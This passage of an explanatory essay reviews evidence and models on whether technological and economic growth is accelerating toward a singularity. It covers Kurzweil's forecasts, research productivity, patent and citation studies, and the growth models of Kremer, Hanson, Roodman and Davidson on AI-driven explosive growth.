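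Two of his dates have not yet arrived. In the 2005 book, he gave 2029 as the year a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has since repeatedly made the stronger claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". A machine that converses well enough to pass the Turing test could still be unable to repair a roof. Korotayev also found a singularity date of 2029 in Modis's milestones, but the match is a coincidence, since Kurzweil based his forecast on computers and brain research and never fitted the hyperbola.

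Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity comes from a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts reconstructs. He projected that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then perform 10²⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for all living human brains together. He placed the Singularity later, in the mid-2040s, when he expected each year's new computing to exceed that capacity a billion times over.

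AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil gives no clear reason for requiring machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all human brains. If matching all human brains is enough for a profound disruption, his own figures put it in the early 2030s. Keeping the factor of a billion could instead push the date past 2045. A billion is about thirty doublings, and fitting them between about 2032 and 2045 requires one every five months, whereas he reported yearly doubling in 2005. At that yearly rate, machines would reach the threshold in the early 2060s.

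## From 2005: evidence that progress was steady or slowing

In 2005, the year Kurzweil published his countdown chart, Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, reached the opposite conclusion in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*. To measure the rate of invention, Huebner took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a reference book, *The History of Science and Technology*, and divided each year's total by world population. The rate per head peaked in 1873 and fell through the twentieth century. By Huebner's time it had dropped to about seven events per billion people a year, the same as in 1600 (Adler, *Entering a dark age of innovation*, 2005).

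Huebner fitted a bell-shaped curve to the data and projected that the rate of invention would fall below the highest rate of the Dark Ages in 2024. The curve also implied that people had already developed 85% of all the technology that would ever be economically worthwhile, and would reach 95% in 2038. This limit comes from the choice of curve, because the area under any bell curve is finite. The data do fit a bell curve better than an exponential, but they could also fit a decline that levels off.

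Dividing by population matters even more. Multiplying Huebner's curve by the number of people alive gives about 21 events a year in 1873, 41 around 1980, 34 in 2004 and 23 in 2024. The world's total output therefore kept rising for a century after the per-person rate peaked, and Huebner agreed that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth. Modis (2005) argued in *Discussion of Huebner Article* that the people who produce innovations were a shrinking share of the world's population. The total still doesn't support Kurzweil's claim of a doubling every decade, because it took about a century to double.

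Kurzweil told Adler that the list was arbitrary and had "no basis as a measure of innovation". That is fair, but it applies equally to his own milestone charts, which came from similar lists. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, a later comparison found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's counts and the figures in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. As with the milestone series, though, the compilers may share a bias.

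John Smart, who ran a foundation that studied accelerating change, described one such bias, which is that compilers notice new kinds of object and overlook improvements inside existing ones. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, gave the example that the technology under the bonnet of a Toyota Prius has little in common with a Model T's. Huebner answered that if chroniclers of technology don't notice a change, it was probably minor. He also pointed to a bias in the other direction, since the list has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions. Nobody can say which bias is larger without a unit of innovation.

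### Patents

Huebner divided the official count of patents granted to US residents by the US population and found a peak in 1916, which he took as evidence for a bell curve. According to Bailey, the rate had halved by 1985 and then recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999, and Smart found that newer data raised it to 95%. In 2019 the US Patent Office granted about 167,000 patents to US residents, or roughly 510 per million people. The peak on Huebner's chart is below 400, so the patent rate no longer fits his bell curve.

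Other researchers have found the opposite pattern in the same records. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, began with the idea that inventors combine existing inventions. If any two inventions are equally likely to produce a third, the number of new ones per year grows with the number of possible pairs, and so roughly with the square of the existing stock N:

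dN/dt = μN²,

where μ (mu) is a constant. This is hyperbolic growth, with a singularity date. They compared it with US patents from 1835 to 2010 and found three periods. Growth was exponential in the earliest. For most of the twentieth century, the yearly addition rose only with the square root of the stock, so the percentage growth rate was falling. From about 1980 the hyperbola fitted well, and the best fit reached infinity in 2027.

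That forecast has already failed. The Patent Office issued patent number 10,000,000 in June 2018, number 11,000,000 in May 2021 and number 12,000,000 in June 2024. The total would have nearly tripled over those six years on the fitted curve, but it rose by a fifth. Each additional million took about three years, so recent growth has been almost exactly linear.

Solé and colleagues had allowed for this outcome. In a second version of their model, inventors stop drawing on patents once the patents are old. Growth then looks hyperbolic at first and later becomes linear, because the stock of patents still in use stops growing. They also warned that the choice of starting year affected the fit, and that changes in patent office policy had caused some of the jumps in the series.

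Changes in US patent law are the main reason to distrust patents as a measure of progress in either direction. In 1982 Congress created a specialised appeals court that was friendlier to patent holders, and in the 1990s the courts opened the way for many patents on software and business methods. Companies also file patents to protect themselves against lawsuits. Estimates of the share of patents that matter are largely guesswork. *Inventive processes in nature*, another study of innovations per head, assumes that 2% of applications see any real use. If the true share were 4%, its figures for recent decades would double.

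### The cost of one technology at a time

Drexler suggested to Adler that researchers track particular capabilities, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computing, and said that some had followed exponential trends and some had not. Tracking capabilities avoids having to decide which inventions count. A *performance curve* plots the cost or performance of one technology against time or against the total amount produced.

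Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected such data for 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years each. They used them to test several rules for predicting costs. For each technology they pretended to stand at some past date, fitted each rule to the years before it, and compared the forecast with what followed. Two rules came out close together at the top:

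- *Moore's law*, in its general form, has cost falling by a constant percentage every year.
- *Wright's law*, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft, has cost falling by a constant percentage with each doubling of total production.

Moore's law and Wright's law make the same forecast if production grows exponentially, which it roughly did in almost every case. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, and production doubles every three years. The cost then falls by about 7% a year, as Moore's law also predicts. If production began doubling every eighteen months, Wright's law would predict a fall of about 14% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 7%. Under Wright's law, progress can therefore accelerate, but only while production's percentage growth rate keeps rising.

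Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far ahead such forecasts can be trusted. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here μ is the technology's usual yearly change and nₜ is that year's random shock. Shocks are permanent because each year's cost starts from where the previous year's ended. Of the 66 technologies they examined, 53 were improving at a statistically significant rate. The rates vary widely, as this selection from their data shows.

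| Technology | Average change in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | −44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | −10% | 7 years |
| Polystyrene | −6% | 12 years |
| Milk (US) | −2% | 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | Cost rose |

The inflation-adjusted price of coal, the technology Adams began with, rose and fell by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-run trend.

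In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error of a forecast is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where τ (tau) is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past years used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. With five years of data, the expression is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for a forecast twenty years ahead. With 33 years of data, the twenty-year figure falls to 32. The actual squared errors were about twice as large, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. A corrected version of the model matched them well.

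These errors can also show whether progress was accelerating. If it generally had been, costs would have kept coming in below the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, costs came in slightly above the forecasts, meaning that progress was a little slower than the earlier trend. Most technologies improved exponentially, each at its own steady rate rather than an accelerating one.

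The test is limited because both groups took whatever data they could find, many of the chemical series end in 1972, and a slow acceleration could go unnoticed in fifteen years of noisy data. Individual technologies can also beat their trends. The model's central forecast, based on data up to 2013, was that solar modules would cost about 15 cents a watt in 2030, in 2013 dollars. Chinese manufacturers were already selling them for about 10 cents in 2024, much less than the central forecast of 27 cents for that year, though still inside the 95% range.

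Computing is the strongest case for real acceleration. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied six long series covering data storage, data transmission and calculation, each measured in absolute terms and per dollar. Five went back to the nineteenth century. In all six, the doubling time shrank and a plain exponential failed a statistical test, so Kurzweil was right that past progress in information technology had been faster than exponential.

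The same data did not show what kind of acceleration had occurred, because a hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential, and two plain exponentials joined at a break all fitted about equally well. For five of the six series, the version with a break scored slightly better than the hyperbola. The economist William Nordhaus had earlier found a break in computing speeds around the Second World War, when electronics began to replace mechanical parts. A single jump to a faster but steady rate would give no reason to expect another. The singularity dates implied by the hyperbolas were too uncertain to be informative.

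Later evidence suggests that progress held steady or slowed. Kurzweil had expected computing per dollar to double more than once a year after 2001. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the performance per dollar of graphics chips, which do most of the computing for AI, doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021.

### More researchers for the same growth

A steady rate of improvement can also become more expensive to maintain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper that appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, split the growth rate into two parts:

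growth rate = research productivity × research effort.

*Research productivity* is the rate of progress per unit of research effort. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures effort by dividing research spending by the average pay of graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. It then tests whether a constant number of researchers produces a constant percentage rate of growth, as many economic models had assumed.

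Their best-known case is the original Moore's law, under which transistor counts grew by about 35% a year. The rate barely changed between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The next table shows smoothed versions of these figures.

| Year | Research effort (1971 = 1) | Growth per unit of effort | Growth rate |
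|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 1981 | 2 | 17.5% | 35% |
| 1992 | 4 | 8.8% | 35% |
| 2002 | 8 | 4.4% | 35% |
| 2014 | 18 | 1.9% | 35% |

Research effort grows exponentially, productivity shrinks exponentially, and their product stays the same. Each doubling of the transistor count raised the effort needed to keep up the pace by about 14%, though an observer who saw only the last column would think that the technology improved by itself. If that relationship had continued and the industry had frozen its research effort in 2014, the growth rate would have halved within about fifteen years.

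The 18-fold estimate of the fall in chip research productivity depends on whose research is counted. Narrower and broader definitions give falls of between 8-fold and 26-fold, and counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, because Intel was tiny in 1971. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the companies they examined. Productivity has fallen in drug research too.

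Bloom and colleagues found that research effort across the US economy rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, while growth in *total factor productivity*, the output obtained from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold. The economy-wide figures matter because research productivity could fall in every field and still hold up overall if inventors kept opening new fields. Research on electric motors, for example, might become easy just as research on steam engines became hopeless. The overall decline means that new fields had not made up for the exhaustion of old ones.

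Marginal Revolution's *Is research productivity declining in China and Germany?* (2020) reported that the economists Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund had found a similar decline among companies in those countries. An OECD essay on the debate found that although the arguments were intense, there was considerable agreement about the data, and nearly everyone accepted that constant percentage gains had required a growing research effort.

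Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as percentage growth per researcher, and they accept that this definition is a choice. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher rose more than 160,000-fold. By that measure researchers became far more productive. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" This is still the right question for the argument from acceleration, because hyperbolic growth requires a rising percentage growth rate.

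It is less clear why productivity fell. One explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, and another is that they have more to learn before they can make any. The economist Benjamin Jones found that the average age at which people made great inventions and discoveries rose by five or six years per century, according to NBER's *Great Inventions Come Later in Life*. The reasons matter for future progress because a machine could shorten the years of study without making the remaining discoveries easier.

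The steady rate of Moore's law has lasted longer than many people expected. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) gives 3,500 transistors for the leading chip of 1972 and 114 billion for that of 2022, or one doubling every two years. The 2022 figure overstates the trend, though, because Apple made that processor by joining two large chips, so part of the increase came from using more silicon rather than packing transistors more densely.

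### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published an article in *Nature* on how far new work displaces old work. It covered nearly 50 million papers and patents from 1945 to 2010, according to UW Clinical Trials' *Disruptive science is leaping forward not limping along* (2023), which disputes the article's conclusion.

Their measure, the CD index, depends on what later authors cite. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors will cite it alone. If it builds on its predecessors, they will cite it together with the works in its reference list. Let a be the number of later works that cite only the paper, b the number that cite both the paper and its references, and c the number that cite only its references. The index is then

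CD = (a − b)/(a + b + c).

The index runs from −1 to 1. If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both the paper and its references, and two cite only its references, the index is 0.4. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the average index fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80 to 90% for patents between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, even though the number of papers and patents grew enormously. This resembles Bloom and colleagues' finding that more and more effort produced a steady result.

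Vincent Holst and colleagues objected in 2024 that missing data had produced the decline. If a database records no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, and the paper scores a perfect 1 once it is cited. Most of these papers do have references, but they are missing from the database, and such gaps are more common for older papers. Suppose that 30% of papers in an early year have no recorded references and score 1, while all the others score 0, so the average is 0.3. If better records later cut the share to 5%, the average falls to 0.05, a drop of 83%, without any change in science. A plotting error left these perfect scores out of the article's charts of the distribution, which made the problem hard to spot.

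The patent data had a similar gap, because they left out citations to patents granted before 1976. A patent from 1980 relied mostly on pre-1976 patents, so it looks more original in the data than it was.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline remains statistically significant in the dataset their critics preferred, with the critics' own measure and with the suspect papers removed. They also said that this dataset contained nearly three times as many papers without references as their original one. Their reply makes it likely that some decline is real. But with millions of papers even a small change is statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't support the original figure of more than 90%. Changes in citation habits are also hard to rule out as a cause, since authors now cite more works than they used to, which lowers the index for everything they build on.

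The article also had evidence from word patterns, which don't depend on reference lists. Verbs such as "produce" and "form" were common in titles from the 1950s, whereas titles from recent decades more often used "improve" and "enhance". This is consistent with researchers increasingly refining what exists, though fashions in titles could change for other reasons.

### Everyday life before and after 1970

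In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon examined how much people's lives changed, which measures of research do not show. He argued that the century from 1870 to 1970 transformed American life in ways that could happen only once. Electric light replaced candles, running water replaced carried water, and cars replaced horses. Homes gained indoor toilets and refrigerators, and antibiotics helped make childhood deaths less common. Since 1970, he argued, rapid progress has been concentrated in entertainment, communication and information, while food, clothing, housing and transport have changed much less.

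Gordon's productivity figures fit that account. Total factor productivity grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970, but only 0.64% a year from 1970 to 2014. Over fifty years, the earlier rate multiplies productivity by about 2.5 and the later one by about 1.4. Growth picked up between 1996 and 2004 as businesses adopted computers and the internet. Bloom and colleagues note that Gordon considered this temporary and expected productivity growth to return, at best, to its rate between 1973 and 1996.

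Tyler Cowen, another economist, had made a similar case in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that the United States had grown rich by settling free land, adopting a few powerful technologies and educating many clever children who had not previously gone to school, and that it had used up most of these advantages. If Cowen and Gordon are right, their arguments support Felten's point that fast growth in computing was not enough by itself.

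Their critics reply that output statistics miss much of what is new. A search engine or a video call may be free to the user and so add almost nothing to measured output. The bank Pictet's methodology document for an innovation index accepts that gross domestic product leaves out work done at home and probably misses some of the gains from better health care. It still treats output as a useful measure of how well people turn resources into things they want.

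The objection is right that official statistics understate progress, but that alone doesn't explain away the slowdown. Statisticians also missed much of the value of antibiotics, clean water and electric light. If they missed the same share of progress in 1950 as in 2010, correcting the figures would raise growth in both periods and leave the slowdown in place. Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the missing share grew a great deal. The economist Chad Syverson tested this possibility in 2017 for the slowdown that began around 2004. He estimated that the slowdown had reduced US output by about $3 trillion a year, far more than existing estimates of the unmeasured value of the internet and related technologies.

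### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford, used the research on falling productivity to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He granted for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence, but disputed how fast their intelligence would grow after that. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion require this growth to be at least exponential, and often hyperbolic, for a long time.

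Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it: the easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. Nick Bostrom had supported the possibility of an explosion by supposing that computers doubled in capability every 18 months under roughly constant human effort. If so, each step must have been getting easier in proportion to the level already reached. Thorstad successfully corrects this use of the historical record by pointing out that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, so each step was getting harder.

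Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up only the steps that take nine-tenths of a program's running time, they can never make the program more than ten times faster. Chip research needs factories, energy and materials, which take time to supply.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, researchers found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This finding depends on how performance is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so each equal gain in points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor. It is not obvious whether that counts as linear or exponential progress in intelligence, which is a difficulty for both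 Thorstad and the people he criticises.

A more serious reply is that progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided that research effort grows faster than research productivity falls. If effort grows more slowly, progress slows down. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include falling productivity. He argues that ideas run out because of the problem being studied, whoever studies it, in response to the suggestion that AI researchers might escape the decline. He is probably right that if the easy discoveries have been made, machines will also be left with the harder ones.

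But we can't use the historical series to predict how fast research effort will grow, because people did almost all the research they cover. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, and research effort in the US economy grew by about 4% a year. A company that can run AI researchers could add more of them by buying chips or writing better software, and no period in these records resembles that. The records do give some idea of how much more effort further progress would take. Each doubling of the transistor count under Moore's law took about 14% more research effort. If a doubling in AI capability raised the available research effort by more than the next doubling required, progress would accelerate even as ideas became harder to find. The requirement is much higher for the whole economy, where the figures of Bloom and colleagues imply that each doubling of productivity took roughly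 an eightfold increase in effort.

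## From 2020: the argument rebuilt on the history of economic growth

Research effort would grow faster with every advance if each advance supported more researchers. Some economists think something like this happened for thousands of years, because better farming fed more people and more people had more ideas. In 2020 and 2021, David Roodman, Tom Davidson and Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy used that history to argue that economic growth might accelerate again once AI can do people's work. They built on two older models. Both describe an enormous acceleration in past growth, but only one describes it as smooth.

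### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group had fitted a hyperbola to world population without much economic theory. Kremer supplied the theory in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Let p be population, A the level of technology and Y output, which for most of history was mainly food. The amount of land is fixed.

1. Output is Y = Ap^α, where α is less than 1. Doubling the number of people on the same land therefore less than doubles the food, and output per person, Ap^(α−1), falls as population rises.
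2. Population adjusts until output per person is at the level ȳ where births just balance deaths. So p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)). Better technology leads to more people, who are no richer than before.
3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the invention. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to the number of people: A′/A = gp, where g is a constant.
4. By step 2, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Combining this with step 3 gives p′/p = gp/(1−α).

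The percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is the definition of a simple hyperbola. This result depends on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Farmers can all use the same plough design at the same time, though not the same plough, so an invention is worth more in a bigger population and costs no more to make.

Kremer fitted the rule to 37 population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people. The table applies that figure to some of the estimates.

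| Year | Population in millions | Yearly growth by the rule | Recorded yearly growth up to the next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.3% | 1.8% |

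The rule works well between 1000 and 1960. Its predicted growth rate for 5000 BC is too low by a factor of about thirteen, but that hardly affects the overall fit, because the predicted and actual rates are both close to zero. The rule accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, most of which comes from the last few centuries. When Kremer gave more weight to the long early intervals, the coefficient barely changed, but the share of variation explained fell to 62%.

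Kremer also had evidence that doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If all five started with similar technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, the largest had the most inventors. By 1500 their technology ranked exactly by size. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the Australians' boomerangs and spear-throwers. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer put the odds of getting this order by chance at 1 in 120.

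This is probably the best evidence for the theory, but there are only five cases, and large landmasses have other advantages, such as more plant and animal species that people can domesticate. The model also predicts population densities inaccurately. When Kremer set its constant to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated density.

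### Three speeds of growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with rapid changes between them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, suggested that a new way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. It then starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and eventually dominates it. The version of the model from 2000 that he preferred has these periods:

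| What grew | When it began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Output from hunting and gathering | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 152-fold |
| Output from farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Output from industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

If another growth mode arrives and is faster than industry by one of these three factors, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson estimated the arrival date in several ways. Some gave years that had already passed, and the rest gave years between 2067 and 2120.

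The agreement between the three factors makes the forecast look more precise than it is. One of them compares the growth of brains with the growth of an economy, so only two come from human history. The forecast also depends on the formula that joins the periods. When Hanson just added the exponentials, the fit was almost as good, but he needed an extra mode between farming and industry, and the next doubling time came out anywhere from about 18 days to four years.

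His preferred version also fits recent growth poorly. A 6.3-year doubling time means growth of over 11% a year, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson explained this by saying that the change from farming to industry was gradual and only half complete. But his formula still implies growth of about 5% a year in 2000 and nearly 6% now, while the actual rate has been closer to 3%.

### Output since 10,000 BC

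In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) asked whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions might be random variation around a single smooth acceleration. He used estimates of world output that run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, when 4 million people each lived on the equivalent of $400 a year, to $73.6 trillion in 2019 (in 1990 dollars). Since most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, the early output figures are essentially population estimates.

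In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate = s·y^B + a random shock,

where y is output and s and B are constants. As in Sandberg's general rule, growth is exponential on average if B is zero, and any larger value gives the smooth part of the curve a singularity date. Roodman's estimate of B was about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The shocks carry forward. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, which earlier fits had ignored.

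Roodman then ran the equation forward thousands of times. Starting from 10,000 BC, output reached infinity in 1527 in the median run, but one run did so before 3000 BC and others still hadn't by AD 5000. Starting from 2019, the median year was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the chance that output would never explode was 1 in 10⁶⁹. These figures account for random shocks and errors in the constants, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong, which is by far the larger uncertainty.

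Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data up to each date and checking where the next observation ranked among the simulated outcomes. If the equation is right, the ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulations, and the four observations since 1990 all ranked low. The industrial revolution was therefore more than ordinary variation, and growth in recent decades has been slower and steadier than the equation implies.

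On a smooth curve of this kind, the growth rate is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left before the singularity. By this rough calculation, a singularity in 2047 implies growth of 6.5% a year in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026, about three times the actual rate. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), the technical version of the work, still gives 2047 as the median date and contrasts this with the more conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

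Like Sandberg, Roodman reads the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation stops applying at some point. In one simulation he added natural resources that production uses up, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the economy is less stable in the long run than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, which is easier to defend than any predicted date.

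### Why growth stopped accelerating

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains both the long acceleration and its end with the *idea feedback loop*. More ideas brought more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke when richer parents began to choose smaller families, from about 1880 in developed countries. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year since then.

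Kremer had already shown that a single equation could cover both periods. He adapted a proposal by the economist Charles Jones, in which each new percentage gain in technology gets harder as technology advances. With the constants that Kremer worked out, and α equal to two-thirds, it reads

A′/A = gp^1.2 / A^0.6.

Before the change in family size, a 1% rise in technology brought a 3% rise in population. The top of the fraction then rose by 3.6% and the bottom by 0.6%, so the growth rate rose by about 3%. Afterwards, population grew at its own pace, say 1% a year, so the top rose by 1.2% a year however fast technology improved. The bottom rose equally fast when technology grew by 2% a year, so growth settled at that rate. Davidson makes the same point in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, arguing that models with diminishing returns to research need a growing population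 to sustain even steady growth, so they fit the record since 1880.

The equation also implies that technological growth fades towards zero if population stops growing. Davidson gave this family of explanations a probability of about 75%, and expected growth to slow this century unless AI changes that.

Davidson examined several growth models, and the results favour his explanation that growth stopped accelerating because population stopped responding to output. A critic could instead put most of the weight on ideas becoming harder to find, which Bloom and colleagues documented. But in the models, growth would have kept accelerating despite the falling returns to research if population had kept responding to output. Without that response, the acceleration would have ended even if returns had fallen much less. These results come from models and can't be tested by experiment.

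### Output that buys workers

If AI systems could do everything human workers do, a company could use its profits to build more workers. The loop would run again, with AI systems in place of children. Paul Christiano and the blogger Scott Alexander had suggested this before Davidson worked it out in detail.

Growth would accelerate if doubling everything that output can buy more than doubled output. At present, output can buy capital and research. If capital receives a third of all income, doubling it multiplies output by 2^(1/3), an increase of 26%. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, productivity doubles when research effort rises about eightfold, so doubling research effort eventually adds another 26%. Together they raise output by 59%, which is less than double, so growth isn't self-sustaining without more people.

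Now suppose that output can buy workers as well, and that only land and other natural resources, which earn perhaps a tenth of income, stay fixed. Doubling everything else raises output by a factor of 2^0.9, and the extra research again multiplies it by 2^(1/3). Growth accelerates because output more than doubles, rising 2.35-fold. The calculation already includes the falling productivity of research, so that fall alone is not an objection to Davidson's argument. He found the same pattern in a wide range of standard growth models, including some designed only to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century.

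Most economists had avoided such results by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for work of this kind, joked about theories in which a quantity will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". But Solow assumed a constant rate for convenience, as Roodman points out, and the assumption implies that a rich society improves its technology no faster than a poor one.

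Davidson defines *explosive growth* as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, a rate that doubles output in about two years and eight months. He thinks this would require AI to speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks in producing goods and services, doing research, and putting new technology to use. In many of the models, the exact condition is that the *elasticity of substitution* between capital and labour exceeds 1. In practice, this means that some quantity of machines, perhaps a very large one, can completely replace any worker.

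### Davidson's odds

Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time to cause explosive growth by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then do so at more than a third. Multiplying the two gives a probability of at least 10%. His best guess was about 30%.

He took the first of these numbers from surveys and reports written by 2021, including a survey of AI practitioners who gave full automation a 30% or 60% chance by 2080, depending on how the question was worded. AI has since advanced much faster than most forecasters then expected, so the number now looks too low. The second number estimates how an economy would respond to such AI, and progress in AI models is much weaker evidence about that.

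Economists who forecast growth were far more cautious. In the survey Davidson used, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average under 5% a year until 2100. The experts saw twentieth-century growth rates and weren't asked about advanced AI, so their answers mostly reflect what they expect if nothing fundamental changes.

William Nordhaus challenged the argument more directly by looking for early signs of explosive growth in American data up to 2014. If machines were about to replace labour throughout the economy, for example, capital's share of income should have been rising quickly. In five of his seven tests, the data were not moving in the expected direction, and the other two suggested an explosion around 2100. Davidson accepted this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would begin before about 2040. Roodman's equation gave an even chance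 of it by 2043. When Davidson altered a similar equation to start from the actual growth rate of recent decades, about 3.5% a year, the explosion came roughly forty years later.

### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

The claim that growth accelerated for ten thousand years depends on very poor data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on long-term risks, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seemed to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological estimates that economists had not used, and found that the best-grounded ones were at least slightly at odds with a smooth acceleration. A single jump in growth around the industrial revolution fitted the evidence at least as well.

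Christiano agreed in a reply under the post that much of the early evidence is weak, and Kremer's own table supports this. In the table, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,130 years from then until 1500, so growth sped up. But if the world had 255 million people in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth would have slowed down. An error that large is entirely possible, because only a few censuses survive from that time.

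Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration. Growth clearly accelerated over several centuries after 1500, where the data are better, and a model with one sudden jump fits this pattern badly. Separate periods of growth also need more constants than a single curve, and extra constants improve a model's fit to almost any data. These are good arguments about which model to prefer, but the evidence for acceleration before 1500 remains very weak. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky called the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with the idea feedback loop.

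Roodman replied differently in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*. Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to output (B = 1). Any B above zero implies a singularity at some date, and Roodman's estimate was 0.55. He also thought it quite possible that growth had accelerated in separate episodes, perhaps all of them now past. But episodes don't rule out another acceleration. Hanson's model consists entirely of such episodes, and if each new mode is over a hundred times faster than the last, the modes after the next one would follow within days.

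Garfinkel's criticism therefore weakens the forecast of a date much more than Davidson's argument about AI. The date comes from extending a curve that depends on the ancient data. The claim that output could buy AI workers, and that growth would then accelerate, depends only on the modern growth models and the assumption about what AI can do.

### The limit on steady growth

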